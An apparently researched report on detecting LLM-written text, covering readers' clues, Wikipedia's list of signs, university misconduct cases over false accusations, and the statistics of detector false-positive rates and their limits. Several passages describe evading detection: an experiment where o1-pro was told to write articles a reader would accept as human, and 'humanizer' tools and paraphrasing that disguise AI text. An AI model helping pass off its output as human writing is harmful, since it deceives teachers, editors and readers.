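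Experts' clues would probably work better on some kinds of text than on others. Spun phrases such as "attractive resonance" are not typical of LLMs, so an expert might be less likely than an ordinary reader to attribute a spun paper to ChatGPT. A machine-translated essay is harder to judge, because it may have correct grammar and few of the lively word choices that experts credit to people. If an LLM did the translating, the essay may also contain words that the model overuses.

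Milička and colleagues describe an experiment in which novice and experienced teachers judged whether essays were written by learners of English or by an LLM. The novices could not tell them apart. The experienced teachers did slightly better with high-quality essays but failed with weak ones, and both groups were overconfident. The explanation offered was that experienced teachers did not expect an LLM to write badly, so they mistook poor LLM essays for students' work.

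Russell, Milička, Zaitsu and their colleagues did not ask readers to distinguish LLM text from human drafts that had been run through a translation program or a spinner, so their results give no error rates for these comparisons. This would be simple to test, for example by adding translated human articles to Russell and colleagues' batches without telling the readers.

### Wikipedia's list of signs

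Readers who want to learn the clues often turn to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing. Volunteers who clean up AI text on the site wrote it as advice, not official policy. It lists dozens of habits, with examples from Wikipedia pages. The editors acknowledge that people have many of the same habits.

| Sign on the list | Human writing that shows it too |
|---|---|
| Promotional words such as "nestled" and "vibrant" | Travel guides and advertising |
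| Naming the media outlets that have covered a subject | Press releases |
| "Not just X, but Y" | Articles that correct common misconceptions |
| Changing the noun to avoid repeating it | Work by people taught to avoid repetition, as in many Italian schools |
| Heavy use of bold type | Software manuals, fan sites and sales pitches |
| Curly quotation marks | Text typed in Microsoft Word or on a Mac with the usual settings |

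Translation programs stay close to their source, so if an author calls a museum "the gallery" and then "the institution" in an Italian draft, the English version will probably do the same. The reader would then see a listed sign of AI writing, though the author learned the habit at school in Italy.

The editors also list signs that don't work, including perfect grammar, formal or "robotic" prose, and a mixture of casual and formal language. Untrained readers rely on some of the same clues. The editors note that the mixture may mean the writer is young or neurodivergent, or works in a technical field.

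Some editors paste in a chatbot's closing remarks, leave blanks unfilled or include web links with a tracking tag that names ChatGPT. These traces are stronger evidence than any feature of style on the list. Even the tag proves only that ChatGPT was involved, because a person may have used it to find sources for text they wrote themselves.

The guide cites Russell and colleagues' finding that heavy LLM users are right about 90% of the time, and wrongly concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one false accusation. As with a detector's flags, the share of tags that are wrong depends on how many of the pages are AI-written. The study's five experts, judging alone, caught 87% of the LLM articles on average and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If half of all pages were AI-written, about 6% of such a reader's tags would be wrong. If one page in ten were, 37% would be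 wrong.

Wikipedia could measure how often its list of signs of AI writing misleads people. The editors treat any text from before ChatGPT's release as human and concede that some of it looks convincingly like AI output. Volunteers could apply the list to a random sample of page versions from before the release and count how many they would flag as AI-written, much as researchers test detectors on old web pages.

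### Words that people adopt or avoid

A word list also goes out of date. The Wikipedia editors list 19 words typical of ChatGPT's output from 2023 to mid-2024, including "delve" and "tapestry". They list 12 for the following year and only four, plus some phrases about media coverage, for the period since mid-2025. They also report that OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.1 use fewer em dashes after the habit became notorious.

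Human writing is changing as well. The editors cite research that found that LLMs had influenced spoken language, including podcasts, by 2024. Geng and Poibeau suggest that people and LLMs may be influencing each other's language. A person who picks up "underscore" from AI-written reports will use it without any LLM's help. Others avoid the listed words so that nobody accuses them of using an LLM. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* gives this as a reason not to build a detector on word lists alone.

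Both trends make a word weaker evidence that an LLM wrote a text. Suppose LLMs wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a certain word appears in 20% of the LLM essays and 1% of the human ones. The word is then in 20 LLM essays and nine human ones, so an essay that contains it has a 69% chance of being LLM-written. If newer models use the word in only 4% of their essays and people now use it in 2% of theirs, it is in four LLM essays and 18 human ones, and the chance drops to 18%. These figures are invented, but they show how a reader who learned the list in 2023 and still relies on it could become less accurate.

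Wikipedia's list still circulates as advice. The University of Calgary (2025) discourages using detectors, partly because of their false positives, but repeats examples from the list, such as "It's important to". It adds that many people use these phrases without AI.

To test whether a model could avoid the signs experts look for, Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook, gave it to o1-pro and told the model to write articles that a reader with the guidebook would accept as human. The experts' majority vote still identified all 30 articles as AI-written, partly because new patterns replaced the old ones, such as giving everyone a title like "Dr." or "Prof." But Expert 3, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, identified none. Expert 1 wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles in this batch, up from at most two in any earlier batch. Some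 careful readers may therefore start to suspect more human writing once LLMs avoid the obvious signs.

### LLM text that readers accept as human

Untrained readers mistake LLM text for human writing about as often as the reverse. The four weak readers in Russell and colleagues' first batch failed to identify 43% of the GPT-4o articles as AI-written. In the Japanese survey, more people thought a human had written GPT-o1's comment than thought so of the comment a person wrote.

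Evidence on whether newer models are harder to spot is mixed. Zaitsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. In their own survey, GPT-o1 fooled more people than the older GPT-4o, and readers were more confident in their judgments of it. But each model supplied only one comment, so its subject or wording could explain the difference. Loth and colleagues found that readers did no better with small open models than with larger ones. Once accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing, a better model can't lower it much further.

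Experienced readers start out more accurate, so their accuracy can fall further. Expert 3 caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but 17% of the undisguised o1-pro ones, while the other four experts caught at least 90% of the o1-pro articles.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters picked out LLM answers to an online survey with considerable success. According to the paper, this was mainly because respondents made no effort to disguise the answers, and the method will probably work only for now.

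The Czech, Japanese and expert experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how well people recognise LLM text in 2026. The experts' results with o1-pro suggest that some experts would still recognise text from newer models, but finding out which experts can do so would require a new test on texts of known origin.

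## What a false accusation costs the writer

A mistaken suspicion that an LLM wrote a text does little harm until a teacher, editor or employer acts on it. Most documented disputes come from universities, which hold hearings and keep records that courts can review. Courts and adjudicators mainly decide whether the university followed its rules and had enough evidence. Their decisions rarely establish who wrote the text, even when the student wins, and an innocent student can still lose.

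### A Turnitin score of 100% at Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, received a zero for a history essay. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with it. His professor, Micah Oelze, reported that Turnitin's detector had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Newsday reported that the university had also found the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student.

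Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. On December 3 Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, confirmed the violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to make its own decision, but that its system seemed to hold students responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later.

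Newby sued in July 2025. Adelphi's code of conduct required a "preponderance" of the relevant information for a finding of misconduct, meaning that misconduct had to be more likely than not. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that Oelze's email undermined his own report, that Lacombe had ignored the parents' detector results, and that Newby did not get the adviser the code promised him. She also objected that the same official had decided both the case and the appeal.

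Judge Marber ruled only that Adelphi had no valid basis for its finding against Newby, though CBS News reported in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* that the court found he had not used AI to cheat. The two scores of 0% would not have settled that question either, since a detector that misses most LLM text also gives low scores to LLM essays.

### An expulsion that the courts upheld

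Haishan Yang, an international doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, lost his federal court case. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour exam that allowed course materials but banned AI tools. The four faculty members who graded it suspected he had used ChatGPT. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that they put the questions to ChatGPT and got examples and phrasing nearly identical to Yang's. They also found that his answers included ideas the course had not covered and were unlike his earlier writing in style.

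Yang sent a 35-page denial, and an advocate represented him before a panel of five staff and students. The panel unanimously concluded that he had more likely than not used AI, and ordered his expulsion. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and cited irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony as evidence. It did not rely on detector evidence. A federal court dismissed one of Yang's lawsuits in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026 because substantial evidence supported the panel's decision.

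The comparison with ChatGPT was probably the strongest evidence about the text itself. How strong it is depends on how closely other candidates' answers resembled ChatGPT's, because competent answers to the same question share much of their content. Hao describes a program called GPTCollider, which compares exam essays with a large pool of AI essays (for example, 200) on the same question. Running answers written before ChatGPT existed through such a comparison would show how much overlap is normal.

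### Synonyms from Google

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) once their university has rejected their appeal. In its *Casework note* on AI and misconduct, the OIA says that the university must prove its case on the balance of probability, and that the student does not have to disprove it. The university should share all its evidence, including detector reports, and consider whether its suspicion reflects a disability or a second language. In July 2025 the OIA also published summaries of six complaints. These are four of them:

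| Student | Evidence against the student | Penalty | Result of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| International student who looked up synonyms | Turnitin score, oral exam | Module retake, degree mark lowered by 10% | Partly upheld |
| International student who used Grammarly, a writing assistant | Turnitin score, oral exam | Zero and resubmission | Upheld |
| Autistic student | Detector score, comparison with other essays | Zero, with any retake capped at a pass | Upheld |
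| Postgraduate with faulty references | Turnitin score, fake references | Failed module, with resit marks capped | Settled, with a fresh hearing |

*AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which a student told oral examiners that they had used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university later reported this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA found no such admission in the transcript. The university had not asked for notes or drafts, though its own rules required it to, or considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA did accept a separate finding that someone else had helped the student more than the proofreading rules allowed.

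The OIA reported that the university reconsidered and found no misconduct by the autistic student, but it reported no such finding for the other three. Their cases document unfair procedures, and the students may or may not have used AI improperly. The OIA also publishes only a selection of its cases. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it judged 61% of complaints about academic discipline "not justified" that year. Those complaints covered every kind of academic misconduct and made up 5% of 4,234 complaints, or roughly 210.

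### Thousands of referrals in Australia

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). It said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

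These figures are hard to reconcile. If the documents are right, only about 600 cases had nothing to do with AI. But if all the cases that ACU did not dismiss, three quarters of the total, ended in confirmed breaches, about 2,250 of those breaches had nothing to do with AI. Either the documents overcount AI cases, or many cases ended without a confirmed breach or with a finding unrelated to AI. ACU would not say how many accusations were false.

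A nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her not getting a graduate job. After Turnitin attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI, the student submitted dozens of pages of evidence. When the student asked for more of the university's evidence, they received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Officers also asked students for their internet search histories, which put the burden of proof on the accused. The university says it no longer does this.

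ACU had warned its staff about false positives in May 2023. Its *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* explained that the score does not in itself indicate misconduct, and Turnitin gives its customers similar advice. The ABC's documents nevertheless indicate that ACU regularly relied on the report alone. The university says it immediately dismissed any case where the report was the only evidence. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025.

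The University of Melbourne also requires evidence beyond a detector score before staff report a student. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the Melbourne student magazine *Farrago*, a tutor says the university pays for 30 minutes of marking per essay, while a thorough check for AI takes about two hours. A rule against relying on scores alone may therefore achieve little unless markers are also paid for the extra time.

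Many universities may not know how often they accuse students wrongly. In *FOI_25-148 Academic misconduct and misuse of artificial intelligence*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the University of East Anglia said its records do not separate AI cases from other misconduct. Checking one year's 453 plagiarism and collusion investigations by hand would have taken 75.5 hours, more than it was willing to spend.

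### Penalties, time, money and trust

The formal penalties in these cases ranged from a three-hour workshop to expulsion. A mild penalty can still matter because it leaves a record. Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion.

Delay is the best-documented harm. Fourteen months passed between the accusation against Newby and the court's ruling. A Melbourne student whom Farrago interviewed heard of the allegation four months after submitting the essay. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the university dropped the case the following week. Delay also weakens a student's defence. The international student who had used Grammarly argued, in an appeal the university rejected, that the long gap between submission and oral exam had affected their recall.

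Legal fees are harder to document. Newby asked the court to make Adelphi repay his tuition, fees and related costs, but Marber's order covered only the finding, the record and the penalty. Most students probably can't afford to sue, so the court cases come from an unrepresentative group.

The evidence on stress comes mainly from accused students' own accounts. Newby told CBS, "I felt like my life was over", and the Melbourne student described feeling "stressed, distraught and confused". Nobody seems to have compared the health or grades of wrongly accused students with those of similar students who were not accused.

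An accusation can also damage trust between students and teachers, especially when the teacher can't explain it. Creo and Ranganath describe an invented case in which a professor accuses a student because a detector reported "95% AI" and then has no reasons to give at the hearing. The Melbourne student had a similar experience, learning at the hearing that the staff also considered the technology unreliable.

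Harm to writers outside universities mostly has to be inferred. Madeleine's lost job is the closest thing to direct evidence in these cases, and she cannot know how much the missing results mattered. An employer or editor who suspects an applicant or author of using AI may reject them without giving a reason, so there is no recorded accusation to appeal or count.

Some students change how they write to avoid suspicion. Creo and Ranganath cite news reports of students who add typos, "dumb down" their prose or run it through "humanizers", tools that claim to make AI text look human. Typos and simpler prose may lower a student's marks. If a humanizer uses an LLM to reword a student's own essay, the essay becomes partly AI-written, and a flag that would have been false may become correct. No one has measured how many students do these things.

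### What surveys of students measure

In a spring 2024 survey, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI. The share was 20% among Black teenagers, 10% among Latino teenagers and 7% among white teenagers (Klein, 2024). The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,045 teenagers aged 13 to 18, and a parent of each, for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024, *The Dawn of the AI Era*). Chambers and Kelley cite the survey but misdate it to 2023.

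The survey aimed for 250 Black respondents, so the figure of 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The gap between Black and white teenagers is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error. It could come from the teachers, their software or differences in how teenagers answered the question.

The survey also can't show that the accusations were false. Madden and colleagues found that 40% of the teenagers had used generative AI for school assignments, and that 46% of those users did not have their teacher's permission the last time. That is about 18% of all the teenagers, so some of those who reported a false accusation may have broken the rules.

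Newer surveys measure worry rather than accusations, and worry also harms students who are never accused. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of British students in which three quarters of those who used AI felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. Studiosity, a company that sells student support, paid for the poll. Times Higher Education's *AI 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students* (2026) reports another YouGov survey, of more than 1,200 Australian students, whose concerns included groundless accusations, privacy and unfair competition for grades.

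### The chance of a false flag over a whole degree

A small false positive rate (FPR) adds up over many essays. If a student writes n essays without an LLM, and each has the same chance f of a false flag independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one false flag}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of flagging at least one of 40 human-written essays, if its errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 4%.

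The calculation assumes that a flag on one essay makes a flag on the next no more likely. But the same person writes all 40 essays, often in the same style and with the same editing or translation software, and the university may use the same detector each time. If that combination produces one false flag, it is likely to produce more. The autistic student who complained to the OIA said that the university's software had flagged an earlier essay, and that the university had accepted it as genuine.

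Suppose 1,000 students write 40 essays each. The table compares a university where every student has an FPR of 1% with one where 50 students have an unusually high rate. The numbers are invented, and the average FPR is about 1% in both.

| Students | FPR per essay | Students with at least one false flag | Students with at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1% | 331 | 61 |
| **Unequal rates:** | | | |
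| 950 students | 0.5% | 173 | 16 |
| 50 students | 10% | 49 | 46 |

When false-flag rates differ between students, fewer students ever get a false flag (222 instead of 331), but nearly all of the 50 get several. They average four each and account for about half of all false flags. A disciplinary panel might take a second flag as confirmation of the first, even though these students are almost certain to get a second false flag. A university that punishes second offences more severely would then punish these students most.

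A flag leads to an accusation only if someone acts on it, so the chance of an accusation is lower than these figures. How much lower depends on how carefully staff check flagged text.

### International students and visas

Some detectors flag second-language writers' essays much more often than native speakers' essays, but no one has measured how often this leads to an accusation or a penalty. A Melbourne tutor told Farrago that students who write in the structured way taught to learners of English tend to get flagged, which fits the detector tests but is one person's impression. The OIA receives a disproportionate number of complaints from international students, but it attributes this largely to fees, refunds and visas, and says generative AI has not been an area of rapid growth in its casework.

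For an international student, expulsion can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. Yang's expulsion ended his record in the American government's database of international students, and with it his legal status. The Minnesota Daily reports that he seems to be the first student the university expelled over AI, and that he filed a complaint alleging national-origin discrimination. His case proves that a student can lose a visa over an AI accusation, but not that this has happened over a false one, because the panel and the courts ruled against him.

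In its annual report for 2025, the OIA advised universities to complete appeals promptly so that they find any errors before a student loses a visa. The advice concerned disputes over attendance and fees, but the same reasoning applies to accusations of AI use, since a student who has already had to leave the country may gain little from winning an appeal.

### Undetected cheating and guesswork

Undetected cheating also does harm. Hao argues that AI essays undermine test scores, which institutions use as evidence of a person's own thinking and language ability. Honest students then compete for places and jobs with people who did not do the work. The OIA acknowledges that the complaints it receives can't show how much improper AI use universities miss.

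AI use is widespread. DeJager (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of American high school students said they had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports Turnitin's finding that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written. That figure comes from Turnitin's own detector and doesn't show how many teachers allowed AI.

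If a university bans detectors, staff will still suspect some essays and have to judge them by eye. If 100 of 1,000 essays were by LLMs, readers who judged them as accurately as the four weak readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment judged articles would catch 57 and wrongly suspect 468. A detector with a 90% true positive rate (TPR) and a 1% FPR would catch 90 and wrongly flag nine. The Minnesota panel did not rely on a detector, and Yang lost partly because the panel trusted the graders' judgment.

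Teachers have some advantages over the readers in that experiment. They may know a student's earlier writing, and they can ask the student about drafts or content. But comparisons with earlier work can also mislead, especially if the student has since improved or had a tutor's help. The OIA therefore wants students to see which pieces the university is using and to comment on them.

Universities can also set work that reduces the need for detection. The University of Sydney permits AI in some assessments, and Melbourne is moving towards oral exams and supervised tasks. These changes should reduce both cheating and false accusations, but the tutor who spoke to Farrago objects that they could push out the essay, which teaches students to structure an argument and think independently.

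## Capping false accusations when only the text is available

A moderator reading a product review or an editor with an anonymous submission often has no drafts to examine and no author to question. They can still set a limit in advance on how often they will wrongly accuse human writers, and use a detector only if it stays within that limit.

### Choosing the error rate before the detector

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call a limit on the false positive rate a policy cap. The user calibrates every detector to the same rate and compares how much LLM text each one catches. This is fairer than comparing detectors at the same score, because a score of 0.8 means something different in each product.

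Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages in six genres, all from before 2020. For each passage, each of four LLMs (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote one on the same topic at about the same length. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) of four detectors at three caps, with the range across the four LLMs.

| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
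|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.9% to 99.1% | 99.7% to 99.9% | 99.7% to 99.9% |
| Originality.ai | 48.7% to 92.5% | 77.0% to 99.2% | 86.3% to 99.6% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 97.1% to 99.8% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 output | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

When the false positive rate (FPR) was capped at 0.5%, only Pangram kept its detection rate for all four LLMs. GPTZero's detection rate fell from at least 97% to zero, probably because of how it reports scores. Its FPR was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages must have scored as high as nearly all the LLM text. The only way to get below 0.71% was to flag nothing. For a user who could accept an FPR of 0.71%, GPTZero would have been better than Originality.ai on three of the four LLMs.

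The sample of 1,992 passages was too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%, which amounts to a fifth of a passage. Pangram flagged one passage, or 0.05%, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.28%. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the results, so the rates on new passages could be higher.

### Genre and length

To compare genres, Jabarian and Imas gave each detector a separate threshold for each one, choosing the value with the largest gap between TPR and FPR. These are the resulting FPRs:

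| Genre | Human passages | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.50% | 0% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.13% |
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |

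The two shortest genres had most of the highest false positive rates (FPRs). Reviews also differ from novels in style, so length may not be the only cause. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's FPR reached 2.5% in one genre and GPTZero's reached 3.3%, while Originality.ai returned no score for some of them.

A cap on the false-accusation rate across the whole collection still allows a high rate in one genre. At 0.5%, a detector may wrongly flag about ten of the 1,992 passages, and all ten could be among the 100 restaurant reviews.

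### Re-tests with newer models

Four teams tested commercial detectors again in 2026, and all of them included Pangram. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected 495 passages that 99 well-known authors had published before 2022. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 5,000 abstracts from a scientific journal. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 public datasets.

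| Test | Human texts | Flagged by Pangram | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | 0.11% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | 0.04% |

Only the last two tests are large enough to show that Pangram meets a 0.5% cap on texts like these. A Pangram employee co-authored the largest test, and the test's datasets are public, so the detector may have trained on some of them.

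GPTZero also made no false accusations in the two smaller tests. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 passages, or 4%, and 16 of the 19 were fiction. In the 2025 audit it had wrongly flagged 0.11% at a threshold of 0.5. The newer version or the different texts could explain the rise, so a cap verified in 2025 needs checking again. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Originality.ai tends to label human text as AI.

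A detector with a low false positive rate can still miss AI text from newer models. Epoch AI found that Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each caught at least 99% of what Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a basic prompt. When the models imitated a real author's style from five sample passages, Pangram caught 90%, GPTZero 89% and Originality.ai 82%. For scientific writing, the rates were between 71% and 76%.

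Nakajima and Mizuno found much larger gaps. They had 23 LLM versions reduce human abstracts to key points, then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. Whether these count as misses depends on the definition of AI-written text.

### A threshold that carries a guarantee

Jabarian and Imas's caps describe passages that they had already scored. A statistical method called conformal prediction extends a cap to texts that nobody has scored yet. The tester scores n texts known to be human, then the new text, and calculates

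$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of human texts that score at least as high as the new one}}{n + 1}$$

If a person wrote the new text under the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that its p-value is 0.1% or less is at most 0.1%. A tester who flags only texts with p-values that low therefore has an FPR of at most 0.1% with any detector, though a bad detector will catch little LLM text.

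With n human texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% cap needs at least 999 of them. With 999 texts, the tester flags a new text only if it outscores all of them. If two of them score at least as high, its p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, and the tester does not flag it. The 391 passages that Ozaman used to calibrate a Kazakh detector were too few to guarantee a cap below 0.26%.

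This guarantee is an average over all the reference sets a tester might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines how far the true FPR for a single set can exceed the cap. With 999 reference texts and a 0.1% cap, the true FPR exceeds 0.2% for about one set in seven and 0.3% for one in twenty. With 9,999 texts, it exceeds 0.2% for about one set in 200.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliably Bounding False Positives* that longer texts tended to get higher scores, so a single threshold let many short LLM texts through. They sorted the human texts into bands by length and set a threshold for each band. But each band then needs its own 999 texts for a 0.1% cap on false positives. Ten equal bands from their 5,000-text reference sets hold 500 texts each, too few for a cap below 0.2%.

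The cap also applies to only one decision rule. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate detector for each of their 23 LLM versions and capped each detector's false-positive rate at 1%, but 11.9% of the human abstracts triggered at least one detector. Someone who tries several detectors and acts on any flag exceeds the cap in the same way.

### Text from a pipeline that the reference set lacks

The guarantee requires the new text to come from the same population as the reference texts. Zhu and colleagues met this condition by drawing both from the same dataset. A university that calibrates on essays written directly in English does not meet it for a student who drafts in Spanish and translates the essay with software.

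Suppose the scores of ordinary essays follow a bell curve, and the university sets its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average, which gives an FPR of 0.1%. If translation raises every score by one standard deviation, 1.8% of translated essays cross the threshold. If it raises them by two, 13.8% do. The p-value of the student's translated essay would still correctly describe how rarely ordinary essays score that high, but it would understate how often translated essays do.

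The tester needs a reference set for each pipeline, because adding a few translated essays to a single set doesn't hold translations to the overall cap. If translations make up 5% of the set, an overall cap of 0.1% still allows an FPR of 2% on them, provided the detector flags no other essays.

Desai and colleagues show how much the choice of reference texts can matter. Their count of 9,687 human texts excludes 2,002 others that they suspected were machine-translated, namely all the texts in other languages and some faulty web pages. The paper's reported accuracy for the full set lets us estimate how often each system flagged the excluded texts. The researchers simply asked Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are general-purpose LLMs, for a verdict.

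| System | FPR on the 9,687 texts | Estimated flag rate on the 2,002 excluded texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0% | About 0.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | About 1.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | About 5% |

Some of these flags may be correct, since a few of the web pages contained AI-written summaries. Even so, a 0.1% cap on false accusations, set using the clean English texts, would not have held for the other texts.

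If a tester doesn't know which pipeline produced a text, they can calculate a p-value against each available reference set and use the largest to decide whether to flag the text. This keeps the FPR within the cap as long as the true pipeline is among the sets. It also lowers the TPR, because the text must stand out from every kind of human writing considered.

Tests of false accusations also lack recent human writing, because testers can be sure a text is human-written only if it predates ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but no one knows how many of those flags were wrong.

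A tester who has to borrow reference texts from another kind of writing should check that the scores behave similarly in both kinds. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) recommends such checks for a related method, which limits the share of wrong findings. That method's guarantee also depends on a condition that real models meet only approximately.

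### A limit on every detector

Even a tester with ideal reference sets and the best possible detector faces a limit, which depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance. For every possible text x, take the probability that a human source produces it, P_H(x), and the probability that a machine source does, P_A(x). Add up the sizes of the differences and halve the total:

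$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_H(x) - P_A(x)|$$

The distance is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they have no text in common. It also equals the largest possible gap between the sources' chances of producing a text from any chosen group. A detector chooses such a group, namely the texts it flags, so

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + TV$$

If the distance is 0.5, no detector with an FPR of 1% can catch more than 51% of machine texts. At an FPR of 0.1%, the limit is 50.1%. The best detector may fall far short of this, as two invented cases with a distance of 0.5 show:

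| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A** | | |
| Only people write it | 50% | 0% |
| Both write it equally often | 50% | 50% |
| Only machines write it | 0% | 50% |
| **Case B** | | |
| Lively prose | 75% | 25% |
| Plain prose | 25% | 75% |

In case A, a detector can flag everything that only machines write, plus one in 50 of the shared texts. It then catches 51% of machine texts, which is the limit. In case B, a human might have written any plain text. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector can flag only one plain text in 25, so it catches 3% of machine texts.

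The formula also implies that the distance between two sources is at least any detector's TPR minus its FPR on them. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector, trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, caught 97.4% of them at an FPR of about 1%, so the distance between the rewrites and human abstracts must be at least about 0.96. Pangram therefore missed most of these rewrites because of a weakness in that version, and better training could fix much of it.

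### Why longer texts help

Schnell recounts that Sadasivan and colleagues used this distance to describe the limits of detection, and showed that paraphrasing LLM text makes it much harder to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues replied, in effect, that a difference too small to see in one text can become clear in a longer text or in several samples. Geng and Poibeau quote the one exception Chakraborty and colleagues make, for human and machine writing that are indistinguishable throughout. Schnell sees no contradiction, because paraphrasing shrinks the distance, while longer texts and more samples make use of whatever distance remains.

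In Case B, each text consists of several passages, and each passage is independently plain or lively with the same probabilities as before. The detector counts the plain passages.

| Passages | Rule | Distance | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag one plain passage in 25 | 0.50 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | Flag if at least 7 are plain | 0.90 | 0.35% | 78% |
| 20 | Flag if at least 11 are plain | 0.98 | 0.39% | 99% |

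Passages in a real essay share an author and a subject, so they are not independent, and the distance grows more slowly than it would if they were. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse but may not bring its error close to zero.

Extra text can also increase false accusations against writers not represented in the detector's model of human writing. Suppose a student's translation software makes three quarters of their passages plain. The rule for ten passages would flag 78% of this student's essays, and the rule for twenty would flag 99%, because longer essays contain more signs of translation, which the detector counts as evidence of an LLM.

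Geng and Poibeau think that researchers disagree about detectability mainly because they make different assumptions about how people use and edit LLM output. The total variation distance also depends on these assumptions, so comparing unedited LLM essays with first-language essays gives a different value from comparing polished drafts with translated ones.

### How to word a claim about a text

A checker who has only the text can properly say how rare its score is among human texts of specified kinds. A university might write, with invented numbers:

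> On version 4.1 of the detector, this 800-word essay scored higher than all but 2 of 5,000 first-year essays of similar length that students submitted here before November 2022. The false positive rate at this score is therefore about 0.04% for such essays (95% interval: 0.005% to 0.14%). Of 300 essays that students wrote in Spanish and put through Google Translate, 3 scored at least as high (1%; interval: 0.2% to 2.9%). The university has not tested essays that an editor or an LLM polished.

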